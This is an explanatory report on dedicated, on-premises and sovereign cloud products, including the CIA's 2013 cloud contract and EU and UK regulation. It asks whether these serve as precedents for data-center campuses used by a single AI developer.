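# Dedicated, on-premises and sovereign clouds as precedents for single-customer AI computing

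## Cloud products built for one customer

Cloud computing is the sale of computing power, storage and software as a service over a network. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs the machines in its own data centers, and customers pay for what they use. Thousands of customers normally share the same buildings, and often the same servers.

For more than a decade, cloud providers have also sold alternatives to their ordinary shared service. In some, the provider installs cloud equipment in the customer's building. In others, it reserves a whole cloud site for one organization or for government users, or promises to keep data and staff under the law of one country. Banks, telecom companies, ministries and intelligence agencies buy these products, mostly because a regulation or security policy prevents them from using the shared service.

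Lawyers, procurement officials and security assessors have had to decide how to treat these products. Their decisions are now relevant to AI computing because AI developers have begun to take the entire capacity of data-center campuses. Whether the company running such a campus counts as a cloud provider, and has the duties of one, depends partly on how well the older products serve as precedents.

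### What makes something a cloud service

The usual starting point is a seven-page document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, settled on a text that, by NIST's count, had gone through 15 drafts. They list five essential characteristics:

- on-demand self-service: a customer obtains server time or storage automatically, without anyone at the provider having to act;
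- broad network access: customers reach the service over a network from ordinary devices such as laptops and phones;
- resource pooling: the provider serves multiple customers from one stock of equipment, assigning and reassigning it as demand shifts, and customers generally do not know exactly where their share sits;
- rapid elasticity: capacity grows and shrinks quickly with need, and to the customer often looks unlimited;
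- measured service: the system meters usage, typically so that the provider can charge for it.

A cloud can deliver finished applications, a platform for building them, or bare infrastructure. The last, called infrastructure as a service, matters most here. The customer rents processing, storage and networking and runs whatever software it likes, while the provider manages the underlying equipment.

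The definition sorts clouds into four deployment models. A public cloud is open to anyone and is located on the provider's premises. A community cloud serves a group of organizations with shared concerns, such as their mission or security requirements. A hybrid cloud links two or more separate clouds. A private cloud is infrastructure "provisioned for exclusive use by a single organization comprising multiple consumers". The organization or a third party may own and run it, and it may be "on or off premises".

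According to Microsoft's *An Inconvenient Truth of the NIST Definition of Cloud Computing, SP 800-145*, public, community and private clouds differ in their intended audience. Who owns or operates a private or community cloud, and where it is located, does not affect its classification. A private cloud can be a ministry's own server room or a hall of Amazon's machines a thousand miles from the only customer allowed to use them.

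The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing makes resource pooling among multiple consumers an essential characteristic of a cloud, yet a private cloud has one customer. The two are compatible because the definition describes that customer as an organization "comprising multiple consumers", which may be its business units. This works well for a bank with forty departments, but less obviously for a customer that runs one enormous job.

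Mell and Grance wrote the NIST definition for federal agencies and made its use by others voluntary. They described the deployment models as a taxonomy that does not constrain how anyone builds or runs a cloud. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, so the definition does not formally cover the classified clouds described below, although its terms still fit them.

### Regions, control planes and tenancy

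Cloud providers organize their equipment into regions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2021), defines a region as a collection of data centers in one geographical area, grouped into at least two physically separate "availability zones" with fast links between them. According to AWS's *Partitions*, the company also groups its regions into partitions, each with its own system for identifying users, and features that link regions work only within a single partition. Oracle's cloud has an equivalent called a realm.

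The control plane is the software that hands out and manages the machines. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives the example of a customer who asks for a new virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The control plane finds a physical server with room for it, allocates a network connection, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials and adds the security rules. Once running, the machine is part of the data plane, which does the computing the customer asked for.

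The two planes can be in different places. AWS sells racks that stand in a customer's building but are controlled from an AWS region elsewhere. AWS warns that if the link between them fails, virtual machines already running will continue, but nobody can launch, start, stop or terminate one until the connection returns.

Tenancy describes which parts of a cloud customers share. A customer who rents a virtual machine gets part of a physical server, and other customers may use the rest. A customer who rents the whole server no longer shares it, but still shares the building, the network and the control plane. A customer who takes a whole region also has its own control plane. Oracle's *Dedicated Regions* defines such regions as "public regions assigned to a single organization", which fits the engineering, since the product is the ordinary cloud with only one customer.

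A cloud region built for one customer may still contain several tenants. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview*, a central team can give each department a separate tenancy with its own administrators, users and policies. The customer has to choose between single tenancy and multitenancy at the contract stage, because Oracle does not convert one into the other later.

### The product families

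AWS Outposts are racks that AWS installs in the customer's building and runs as an extension of its own data centers. An encrypted network link connects them to a "parent" AWS region. AWS monitors and patches the racks, while the customer supplies power, cooling and space and controls physical access. The subscription lasts a term of years, after which the customer renews it or returns the racks. Customers can use only the capacity AWS has installed, so elasticity is limited.

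AWS Dedicated Local Zones are larger than Outposts, and AWS takes on the connectivity and capacity planning that an Outposts customer handles itself. AWS builds each zone for the exclusive use of one customer or one community. The zone can be on the customer's premises, in a co-location center (a data center that rents space to many firms) or at an AWS site, and the customer can set residency or nationality requirements for the staff who run it. The first customer, in 2023, was GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency.

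Oracle's Dedicated Region puts an entire cloud region in the customer's data center. It starts at three racks, can grow to 450, and offers more than 200 of Oracle's cloud services. The 12-rack version that Data Center Dynamics described occupied about 600 square feet. According to Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ*, the customer commits to five years of spending, Oracle owns and maintains the computing equipment within an "Oracle secure area", and the customer keeps the surrounding building running. The region has its own management console, separate from Oracle's public cloud. Vodafone has two of these regions in Milan.

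Government-only regions are older. AWS launched the first GovCloud region in 2011 and later added a second on the other side of the country. US citizens operate both. Microsoft's Azure Government uses physically isolated data centers and networks in the United States. Federal, state, local and tribal bodies, their suppliers, and contractors that handle government data can use it once Microsoft has confirmed their eligibility.

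Classified regions hold secret material and have no connection to the public internet. AWS's Top Secret region dates from 2014. The company described it as the first "air-gapped" commercial cloud, meaning one physically cut off from outside networks (SiliconANGLE, 2017). AWS added a region for Secret material in 2017 and another, Secret-West, in October 2025. It opened Secret-West to cleared defense contractors in mid-2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*). Microsoft also runs Secret and Top Secret clouds.

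Sovereign clouds are the hardest family to define. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign or not?* (2026) says that most people still cannot agree on what sovereignty means. Here the term means a cloud designed to keep data and operations under one jurisdiction's law and people. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, with a region in Germany, is a prominent example. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article by an AWS executive, advertises data residency and operational independence for EU organizations. How much operational independence an American company can provide is as much a legal question as a technical one.

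In some clouds, a partner firm deals with the customer instead of the technology company. With Oracle Alloy, the partner sells Oracle's services under its own brand, sets the prices and houses the equipment, while Oracle supplies the platform and its updates. The partner's staff can do routine patching, and Oracle steps in for outages and unusual upgrades. The Emirati telecom company du uses Alloy to run a "National Hypercloud" for the country's public sector.

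Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped runs on as few as four racks with no connection to Google. Engineers from Google or a local partner operate it, and updates have to arrive on a portable drive. In Luxembourg, according to Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google provides the platform, a company called LuxConnect provides the data centers, and Telindus, an IT services firm, handles day-to-day operation.

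| Product family | Site | Owner of the equipment | Operator | Permitted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks in the customer's building (AWS Outposts) | Customer's data center or co-location space | AWS; racks go back at the end of the term | AWS, remotely from a parent region | One customer |
| Provider-built zone (AWS Dedicated Local Zones) | Customer's premises, co-location center or AWS site | AWS | AWS | One customer or one community |
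| Full region on site (Oracle Dedicated Region) | Customer's data center | Oracle | Oracle | One organization, including its departments |
| Government-only regions (AWS GovCloud, Azure Government) | Provider's US data centers | AWS or Microsoft | AWS or Microsoft, with restrictions on staff | Many agencies and contractors; at AWS, other qualifying US organizations |
| Classified regions (AWS Secret and Top Secret, Azure equivalents) | Isolated, accredited data centers | AWS or Microsoft | AWS or Microsoft; cleared US citizens at AWS | Many agencies, plus approved contractors |
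| Sovereign cloud (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Germany | AWS | AWS, with local staff | Many customers |
| Partner-run cloud (Oracle Alloy) | Partner's data center | Unclear from Oracle's overview | Partner, with Oracle in support | The partner's customers |
| Disconnected cloud (Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped) | Customer's or partner's data center | Unclear from Google's overview; outside vendors ship the hardware | Google or a partner | One customer, or a partner's customers |

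The ownership column is the least certain. Oracle says it owns the equipment in a Dedicated Region, and the return of Outposts racks suggests that AWS owns those too. The other AWS and Microsoft entries are based on how those companies describe their infrastructure, which is weaker evidence than a contract. Providers don't always own the equipment. Microsoft's Azure Local extends Azure services to the customer's own hardware, including at sites with no outside connection.

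### Dedicated, on-premises and sovereign

Dedicated, on-premises and sovereign describe different properties, as the table shows, though sales material tends to run them together. A Dedicated Local Zone at an AWS site is dedicated but not on the customer's premises. The European Sovereign Cloud is sovereign by design but serves many customers. Du's cloud is on-premises for du, because it sits in du's own building, but the agencies that use it are tenants in du's data center.

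AWS has announced plans to let customers attach its Outposts racks to the European Sovereign Cloud instead of an ordinary region. The same rack, in the same place and serving the same customer, could then be part of a sovereign cloud or not, depending on which region it connects to.

Government clouds can serve many customers. AWS opens GovCloud to contractors, commercial companies, universities and non-profits that meet its access rules, so it is not strictly government-only. AWS opened its Secret region in 2017 for the 17 organizations of the US intelligence community, and other agencies could join if they had Secret-level network access and, according to SiliconANGLE, their own contracts. These separate contracts and eligibility checks count against treating the whole federal government as a single customer, and most of these regions look like community clouds in NIST's terms.

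In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, announced a classified cloud built with AWS to connect its laboratories, plants and sites. A cloud that serves one agency with many internal users is close to the textbook private cloud. But NNSA (2026) calls it an "environment" and does not make clear whether any hardware serves the agency alone, so it may be an isolated part of a larger AWS cloud. Any government cloud cited as a precedent for single-customer computing needs the same check for dedicated hardware.

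### Five questions

Labels such as "dedicated" do little to distinguish these arrangements. Five questions work better, and they apply equally well to a campus built for one AI developer.

1. Who has exclusive use, and of what? An Outposts customer has the racks to itself while the control plane serves everyone in the parent region. A Dedicated Region customer has both.
2. Who holds title to the equipment, and who has custody? Title is legal ownership; custody is physical possession and control over who gets in. In a Dedicated Region Oracle has the title, and custody is divided between Oracle's secure area and the customer's building around it.
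3. Who operates the machines? The operator patches and monitors them and may be able to see what they are doing or switch them off. That can be the provider, a partner or the customer, wherever the equipment stands.
4. What falls inside the authorization boundary, the set of components that a security assessment covers? An assessor may examine the provider's software and never look at the room where the racks stand.
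5. Whose law applies? The location of the machines, the home country of the provider and the nationality of the staff can each point to a different jurisdiction.

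## Exclusive use: when a cloud for one customer still counts as a cloud service

Cloud computing became a business of its own because customers shared machines. A retailer needs extra servers in December and a tax adviser needs them in April, so a provider that serves both can buy fewer machines than the two would need separately. Two of the five essential characteristics in NIST's definition, resource pooling and rapid elasticity, reflect this sharing. When a set of machines has only one customer, there is nobody else to pool with and little spare capacity to grow into. The provider may still be selling a cloud service, or it may just be leasing out servers.

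European and British laws require providers of "cloud computing services" and "data processing services" to secure their systems, report incidents and let customers leave. A company whose equipment serves one customer could argue that it provides neither.

### One customer takes over a region

Suppose a customer starts with 10,000 of the 100,000 servers in a region. If its needs double overnight, the provider has to find another 10,000, and a well-run region will probably have most of them free. The customer doesn't know or care which servers it gets. This arrangement has all five of NIST's characteristics of a cloud service.

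Some years later the customer uses 60 percent. The same control plane still allocates the same machines, but the customer can no longer double its use, since that would take 120,000 servers. Even if the provider removed every other customer, this one could grow by only two thirds. The provider has also lost much of the benefit of pooling, because the region is now busy whenever this customer is. At this size the two companies would probably replace list prices with a long contract that reserves capacity and requires the customer to pay for it even if it goes unused. The smaller customers still have an ordinary cloud on the other 40,000 servers.

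If the last small customer leaves a cloud region and one large customer takes all of it, the large customer still launches machines for itself over a network, and the system still meters its use, because the control plane that provides those features hasn't changed. Elasticity now works only inside the region. The customer can move servers between projects within minutes, but once it is using all 100,000, it can't get another until the provider installs one. As in any private cloud, some pooling remains if the customer has many departments, but none if it runs one enormous job.

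Very little changes when one customer's share of the capacity reaches 100 percent. It would be odd for a provider's legal duties to depend on whether one small tenant leaves. A provider could easily let its last small contract lapse to escape cloud regulation, or keep one small tenant to be classed as a cloud service. The change is also reversible, because many customers could have shared the machines all along. If the large customer gives up a third of its servers, the provider can sell them to someone else the next day.

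There is a case for drawing a line before one customer has the whole site. By 60 percent, the parties were planning capacity together and the customer was paying for idle machines, which is closer to leasing a factory than to buying electricity. If that argument is right, the terms of the commitment are a better test than the number of customers on the site, since a customer with 10 percent can sign the same kind of contract.

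### The CIA's copy of a public cloud

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) bought something close to the 100 percent case in 2013, and much of the detail is public because a losing bidder protested.

The CIA opened the competition in June 2012 on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. The winner was to install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, "modified where necessary", and operate it there, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog that also hears complaints from losing bidders. Wheeler (2013), the judge in the later court case *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, called this a "custom clone" of the bidder's public cloud. The contractor had 270 days to get the system running. Four years of ordering would follow, with options for five more, and the CIA capped the first period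 at $600 million.

In its request, the CIA kept as much of the ordinary cloud as it could. It wanted an established commercial provider with a large public cloud. AT&T and Microsoft protested parts of this requirement, and the CIA removed the wording they objected to, but its evaluators still checked that each bidder had a large public cloud. The new system had to add computing power automatically as applications needed it. Bidders also had to submit a catalog of individual services at fixed prices, from which the agencies would order.

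When IBM asked how many data-analysis jobs would run at the same time, the CIA gave no number but told bidders to plan for concurrent users "from multiple organizations". Although one agency signed the contract, the machines would serve a community of agencies, so the contract is a better example of what NIST calls a community cloud than of a cloud with one user.

The CIA also gave surprising weight to the bidders' public products. IBM promised that its cloud for the agencies would scale any application. The agencies were never going to use IBM's existing public cloud, but the evaluators read IBM's final proposal to mean that the public cloud scaled only applications IBM supplied, and they recorded a deficiency that hurt its bid. GAO found their reading reasonable.

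Five companies submitted proposals, and the contest came down to Amazon and IBM.

| | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed price | $149.06 million | $64.8 million |
| Price after the CIA's adjustments | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
| Guaranteed minimum | $25 million | $39 million |
| Technical approach, demonstration | Very good | Marginal |
| Technical approach, written | Exceptional | Very good |
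| Overall risk | Low | High |

The CIA chose Amazon in February 2013. It decided that the better technical solution justified paying about $54 million more over five years.

The guaranteed minimum was the sum the CIA promised for the first year, however little the agencies ordered. It let the contractor recover some of its initial spending on infrastructure and reduced its cost risk. A provider with thousands of customers seldom needs such a promise from any one of them, because it can rent its idle machines to the others, but here nobody else could use them. IBM's minimum was about double the value of the services the CIA expected to buy from it in the first year, so its low catalog prices would have saved the government little at the start. IBM also wanted the right to reopen the agreement later if orders fell short of the minimum. Because of the minimum, the contract was partly a metered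 service and partly a lease, like the one in the 60 percent case above.

#### The protest and the lawsuit

Much of the dispute concerned one of six sample orders that bidders had to price from their catalogs. That order involved analyzing 100 terabytes of data on machines in constant use. IBM first priced a full year of continuous work, as the other bidders did, but its final offer priced a single 36-hour run. The CIA's evaluators calculated that 243 such runs would fill a year and raised IBM's price to match.

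IBM's second complaint was about the CIA's requirement that the contractor certify that all the software it supplied would be free of viruses. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit the promise to software that Amazon had developed itself, which excluded third-party and open-source products in Amazon's proposal, such as the MySQL database. According to Wheeler, Amazon's wording referred to its own standard terms and conditions. A supplier that builds a private copy of its public cloud may also want to keep its standard contract terms.

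GAO upheld both complaints in June 2013. The CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price would cover, so it had not compared the two prices on a common basis, and it had relaxed a term for only one bidder. GAO rejected IBM's other arguments and recommended that the CIA reopen the competition. The CIA agreed, and Amazon sued.

Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon on October 7, 2013, within hours of hearing the arguments, and published his reasons soon afterward. A losing bidder has to show that an error cost it a substantial chance of winning. He found that IBM never had one, writing that "the outcome of the competition was not even close", and that GAO had failed to consider the point properly. He also concluded that IBM had apparently created the pricing dispute to have something to protest if it lost, which IBM denied. In his view, the virus certificate duplicated other requirements, and IBM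 had tried to limit its own responsibility for third-party software. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* reported that IBM said it would appeal, but Amazon was already carrying out the contract.

The litigation concerned fairness in procurement and did not decide what a cloud is. GAO ruled on whether the CIA had treated the bidders equally, and the court ruled on whether IBM had grounds to complain. Nobody disputed that the CIA was buying cloud services. GAO described cloud computing as access to a "shared and scalable pool" of resources, but only in the background to its ruling, where it cited its own earlier report. The contract shows that a demanding buyer and several large suppliers treated a copy of a public cloud, on government premises, as a commercial cloud service. This is useful evidence of practice, but it is not legally binding.

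According to AFP's *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013), AWS executives had previously argued that private clouds were not authentic cloud services because they were cut off from the public internet. Amazon sold computing over the internet, so it had an obvious interest in that position. The argument is also weak, because NIST's definition requires access over a network, but not necessarily the public internet. Within a few years, Amazon itself was describing its Top Secret region as a commercial cloud with no outside connection.

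A better argument against private clouds is that a customer with its own machines has to guess how much capacity it will need and pay for that much even if it uses less. The CIA's guaranteed minimum suggests that this problem remains even when a cloud provider owns and runs the equipment.

### Custom-built services under the EU Data Act

Later laws had to be more precise than the CIA's contract. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, is partly meant to make it easier for customers to change cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 3*, the act covers digital services that let customers draw on a "shared pool" of computing resources over a network, on demand and in amounts that can grow or shrink. The glossary entry *data processing service*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that this definition mirrors common definitions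 of cloud computing and covers infrastructure, platforms and finished software.

The operator of a one-customer region can argue that its computing pool isn't "shared" because no other customer uses it. Article 31 of the act is strong but not conclusive evidence against this reading, because it has a special rule for services built for "an individual customer". That rule would have much less use if every service with a single customer already fell outside the definition. It would still have some, since a program written for one customer can run on servers that many customers share.

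Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 23 - 31)* reproduces the test. A service gets lighter treatment if it meets two conditions:

1. the provider custom-built the majority of its main features for one customer's specific needs, or developed all of its components for that customer;
2. the provider does not offer the service "at broad commercial scale" through its service catalogue.

A provider that meets both conditions does not have to phase out the fees it charges departing customers, help them reach an equivalent level of function on a new provider's infrastructure, or make its service compatible with common EU standards. According to Fondia, a law firm, it must still make open interfaces available and export the customer's data in a structured, machine-readable format. According to the act's explanation of the rule, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 98*, it must also inform prospective customers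 before they sign.

The CIA's cloud would probably fail this test if an EU customer ordered it today. Most of its main features came from Amazon's public cloud and the agencies ordered them from a catalog, although the judge called it a "custom clone". Oracle's Dedicated Region looks even less likely to qualify for the exception, since its selling point is that the customer gets Oracle's ordinary services. In both cases the provider built an installation for one customer without building a new service. A software firm that writes a records system for one ministry can qualify, even if the system runs on rented servers that a thousand other companies use.

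Hard cases will come from services with an unusual physical design. A provider might lay out a site's network, cooling and processors to one customer's specification while still offering the same basic service as elsewhere, access to processors. Article 31 refers to features and components of the service, which suggests that a custom building is not enough to make the service custom-built. Custom processors or networking might count as components. If the provider sold the same design to a second and third customer, it would come closer to offering the service at broad commercial scale.

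#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the act by adding a second light regime for services whose provider has adapted the majority of features to one customer's needs. Adapting a service is easier than building one, so more providers would qualify. But the new regime would cover only contracts from before September 12, 2025, and would keep the duty to reduce and remove switching fees. It would also exclude infrastructure as a service, so a company that sells raw computing power to one customer would not benefit.

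Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes another proposed change, which would expressly allow all providers to charge proportionate penalties when a customer ends a fixed-term contract early. This could matter more to a company that has installed equipment for a single customer, because the penalty would serve much the same purpose as the CIA's guaranteed minimum.

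The package was still under negotiation in mid-2026. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, prepared for a meeting on June 15 where governments would state their overall positions on the Data Act provisions. Ten days later, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU legislation at that stage rarely becomes law within six months, so the original Article 31 probably still applies in December 2026.

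### Private clouds and in-house data centers under NIS2

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, requires companies in important sectors to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It has been in force since January 2023, and member states had until October 17, 2024 to write it into national law, a deadline many missed. The directive treats cloud computing services and data center services as separate categories.

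The directive's definition of a cloud service refers to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". "Shareable" fits the thought experiment better than the Data Act's "shared", because a region with one customer still consists of machines that others could use. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, are more explicit and list private clouds among the deployment models, alongside public, community and hybrid ones. A company that provides a private cloud to one customer is therefore a cloud provider under the directive if its service has the other features in the definition.

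The data center category covers companies that provide the building, power and cooling for IT equipment, when the service is not itself a cloud. The recitals exclude in-house corporate data centers from this category only if the entity owns them, operates them and uses them for its own purposes. A manufacturer that owns and runs a server hall for its own use is therefore not a provider of data center services. It may still have duties under the directive as a manufacturer, and these extend to the systems in the hall.

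The exclusion does not cover a data center that one company owns and another company fills, even with only one tenant, because the owner is not running it for its own purposes.

### The UK bill and its two thresholds

Britain based its current rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, on the EU's earlier cybersecurity directive, and the government is now rewriting them. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which the government introduced in November 2025, covers cloud providers, managed service providers and data center operators. A company that runs machines for one customer could fall into any of these categories, and none requires a second customer.

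The cloud definition again refers to a pool of "shareable" resources. Customers must be able to reach the service remotely from any "authorised location", so a system on a closed network can qualify. A pool counts as scalable and elastic if the system can automatically add "or" release capacity according to demand. A region that one customer has filled cannot grow by itself, but the customer can release machines, which is enough on a literal reading. The definition excludes a service that a person provides solely for their own business. A bank that runs a private cloud for its own branches is therefore not a cloud provider, though a company that runs it for the bank can be.

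Managed service providers connect to a customer's IT systems, on site or remotely, to look after them under a contract. This category could include a firm that operates machines owned by its only client.

The bill sets size thresholds for data centers by "rated IT load", the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment. The rules apply to ordinary data centers from 1 megawatt and to those run "on an enterprise basis" from 10 megawatts. A data center is run on an enterprise basis if a person owns or manages it in connection with their own undertaking and its sole purpose is to provide IT services for that undertaking.

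According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the government told a House of Commons committee that it had set the thresholds to cover the data centers whose disruption would have the greatest impact, without burdening smaller operators. Presumably it expects an outage to hurt many businesses at a third-party center but only one at an enterprise center. That reasoning is weaker when a third-party center has a single customer. A company that rents a whole 2-megawatt hall suffers no more from an outage than one that owns an identical hall, yet the rules cover only the rented hall.

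The bill is also stricter than NIS2, whose exclusion for in-house data centers has no upper size limit. A British company with an 11-megawatt center of its own would have to comply with the bill, although the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the thresholds as "intended to align with EU precedent".

Operators above the thresholds would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. According to the government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, they would also have three months to register, and Ofcom could enter and inspect their premises. The Information Commission, rather than Ofcom, would regulate cloud and managed service providers.

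The bill exempts the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from its data center rules when they provide data center services themselves. It also exempts commercial suppliers to the extent that they provide data centers to the government for material classified as secret or top secret. The data center behind a British equivalent of the CIA's cloud would probably be exempt because it would hold such material, regardless of how many customers it served.

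The difference in size thresholds matters little for the largest sites. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), describes five "AI Growth Zones" that the government has selected as able to support data centers of more than 500 megawatts. A site of that size is more than fifty times the enterprise threshold, so its operator would have duties whether it served one outside customer, many, or only itself.

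The bill was not yet law on December 5, 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons had considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords would take up the Commons' changes on December 7. The data center rules need further regulations before they take effect, and the final wording may differ from the text of November 2025. An amendment tabled by Baroness Kidron in August, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let Ofcom bring a data center of any size into scope if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

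### One user, a custom-built service, a facility for its owner

The laws distinguish between a service with one user, a custom-built service, and a facility for its owner's own needs, though people often treat the three as equivalent. Having one user concerns who uses the equipment, while whether a service is custom-built depends on its design and on what else the provider sells. A facility for its owner's own needs has no outside customer.

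| Arrangement | One user? | Custom-built service? | For its owner's own needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA's 2013 cloud | One contract, many agencies | Probably not; a modified copy of a public cloud | No |
| Oracle Dedicated Region | One organization, often with many departments | No; Oracle's catalog services | No |
| Ordinary region that one customer has filled | Yes | No | No |
| Records system that a supplier writes and runs for one ministry | Yes | Yes | No |
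| A bank's own data center | Yes | Possibly, but there is no provider to regulate | Yes |

The EU's Data Act and NIS2 and the UK bill do not exempt a provider merely because it has one customer. The Data Act reduces some duties for custom-built services, while NIS2 and the UK bill make allowances for facilities that serve their owner. In the United States, however, FedRAMP, the federal security certification program for cloud services, exempts certain systems because only one agency uses them.

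Legislators had reasons not to rely on a simple count of customers. Most of the duties concern the relationship between a provider and whoever depends on it, and a sole customer can depend on its provider more heavily than one of thousands can, since it may have no other source for that much capacity. "One user" is also hard to define. The contract for the CIA's cloud had one signatory, but many agencies used the service, and a company's subsidiaries could count as one user or as twenty. Anyone drafting a definition for AI campuses faces the same ambiguity.

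The exception for an owner's own needs has a similar weakness. Large companies often put buildings and equipment into separate subsidiaries. If a subsidiary owns and manages a data center that serves only its parent, the UK bill's wording leaves it unclear whether the center serves the subsidiary's own undertaking or someone else's. On the stricter reading, moving a data center into a subsidiary would lower the threshold from 10 megawatts to 1, even if its use stayed the same.

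The UK bill and NIS2 would probably treat a sale and leaseback differently. Suppose a company sells its data center to an investor and rents it back, keeping the same servers and technicians. Under the UK bill, the center could still count as an enterprise center, because the company meets the definition if it manages the site for its own use. Under NIS2, the company would probably lose the in-house exclusion, which requires it to both own and operate the data center, and the investor might become a provider of data center services.

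## Ownership and custody of the equipment

An electricity meter usually belongs to the utility, even though it sits on the householder's wall, and the householder may not open it. The householder has custody of the meter, but the utility has title, so it can take the meter back and the householder's creditors can't sell it.

Computing contracts divide ownership and custody in several ways. In an ordinary cloud, the provider has both. In a co-location center, the customer often owns the servers while the center controls physical access to them. A company that runs Microsoft's Azure Local on its own hardware in its own building has both. With AWS Outposts and Oracle's Dedicated Region, the provider owns the equipment and the customer houses it, so the contract terms have to settle what each company may do with it.

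The company with custody of a machine can let an inspector into the room or shut the machine off, while the company that owns it decides where it goes next.

### The terms for an AWS Outposts rack

The contract terms for Outposts are part of the Service Terms that AWS (2026) publishes for all its customers. They seem stable, since AWS (2025) used the same wording on equipment in the previous August's version.

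Under clause 4.2, AWS or its affiliates keep all rights in the equipment, and AWS states that it "is not selling, renting, leasing, or transferring any ownership" to the customer. The customer may not transfer the equipment, or any interest in it, to anyone else, so a company that borrows against everything else in its data center can't offer the rack as security.

Clauses 4.3 and 4.4 make the customer responsible for housing the rack. The building must meet AWS's requirements at all times, and the customer must obtain any licenses needed to install, use and remove the equipment. Although the customer does not own the equipment, it is responsible for any damage to it on site that AWS did not cause, such as damage from a burst pipe.

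Clause 4.5 requires the customer to give people designated by AWS "prompt and reasonable access" to deliver, inspect, maintain and remove the equipment. The customer can't make them sign anything first, and any form they do sign has no effect. A bank or ministry that asks every visitor for a confidentiality agreement would have to change that practice or negotiate different terms.

The customer must also keep its own staff, and everyone else except AWS, away from the equipment. The only exceptions are maintenance that AWS has permitted in writing and emergencies such as a fire alarm or a risk of injury. Nobody may alter or reverse engineer the equipment, and AWS may fit it with tamper monitoring.

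Under clause 4.4, AWS may end the service and remove the equipment if the customer breaches these terms, or materially breaches the wider agreement in relation to Outposts. AWS gives notice where practicable. It can suspend service for misuse remotely, but the equipment is on the customer's premises, so if the customer refused entry, AWS would probably have to go to court to recover it.

AWS has a stronger right to recall Snowball, a portable storage appliance that it ships to customers. Customers must return a Snowball promptly whenever AWS asks, for any reason, and may not let it leave the country while they have it.

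#### Service levels

In its own data centers, AWS offers service-level agreements, which set availability targets and give customers credits when AWS misses them. Under clause 4.7, these agreements do not apply to services that run locally on an Outposts rack. Other AWS commitments also do not apply if they depend on AWS controlling physical security, power, networking or conditions such as temperature. AWS's security certifications cover Outposts and the services on it only where AWS lists them.

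AWS says it excludes the rack from its service-level agreements because the customer controls the building. That is a good reason for AWS to owe nothing when the customer's power fails, but the exclusion also applies when the customer runs the building perfectly and AWS's own hardware breaks down. The customer must still subscribe to one of AWS's two Enterprise support plans for as long as it uses the rack.

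#### The ordinary cloud clause

Under clause 5.8, every customer of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, waives any right to physically access or possess AWS's servers and accepts that AWS may replace its machines. The waiver changes nothing for most customers, because the servers are in AWS's buildings, which they could not have entered anyway.

The same clause applies to customers that run EC2 on an Outposts rack, because a service's terms also apply when it runs locally. Read literally, the clause has these customers waive physical possession of racks in their own buildings. AWS presumably means that they gain no legal right to keep the racks, which would fit with clause 4.2.

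Outposts also come as single servers, which the customer installs, removes and sends back by carrier itself. The customer needs AWS's consent to move a server to another site, and AWS may charge a fee if one goes missing. When it sets out this fee, AWS describes the server as being "in your possession".

### Oracle's secure area

Inside the secure area of a Dedicated Region, Oracle handles all physical work, including data destruction and planned audits of its operations. The customer powers and cools the racks, keeps temperature and humidity within agreed limits, and is responsible for the building's uptime and physical compliance.

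Oracle's custody is therefore stronger than AWS's, but Oracle and its customer still depend on each other. Oracle's engineers have to schedule visits and enter the customer's building to reach Oracle's equipment. The customer can't service the racks, though it could shut them down by cutting the power.

Unlike AWS, Oracle aims to match the service levels of a single site in its public cloud. For computing spread across separate groups of hardware, the target is 99.95 percent availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The target applies even though the customer runs the power and cooling, so AWS's blanket exclusion is a commercial choice as much as a technical necessity. The evidence on Oracle is weaker, however, because it comes from an FAQ about what Oracle "aims" to do, and a signed contract may contain exceptions.

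#### The minimum commitment

When Oracle launched Dedicated Regions in 2020, customers had to commit to at least $500,000 a month for three years, or $18 million in total, according to CRN's *Oracle Introduces 'Dedicated Regions' To On-Premises Cloud*. They could spend the money on any Oracle service, including ready-made business software. The first two customers were Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consulting firm, and a state-linked technology group in Oman.

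Oracle charged the same rates as in its public cloud but required a minimum payment of $500,000 a month, so a customer that used only $300,000 of services would in effect have paid two thirds more than the list price.

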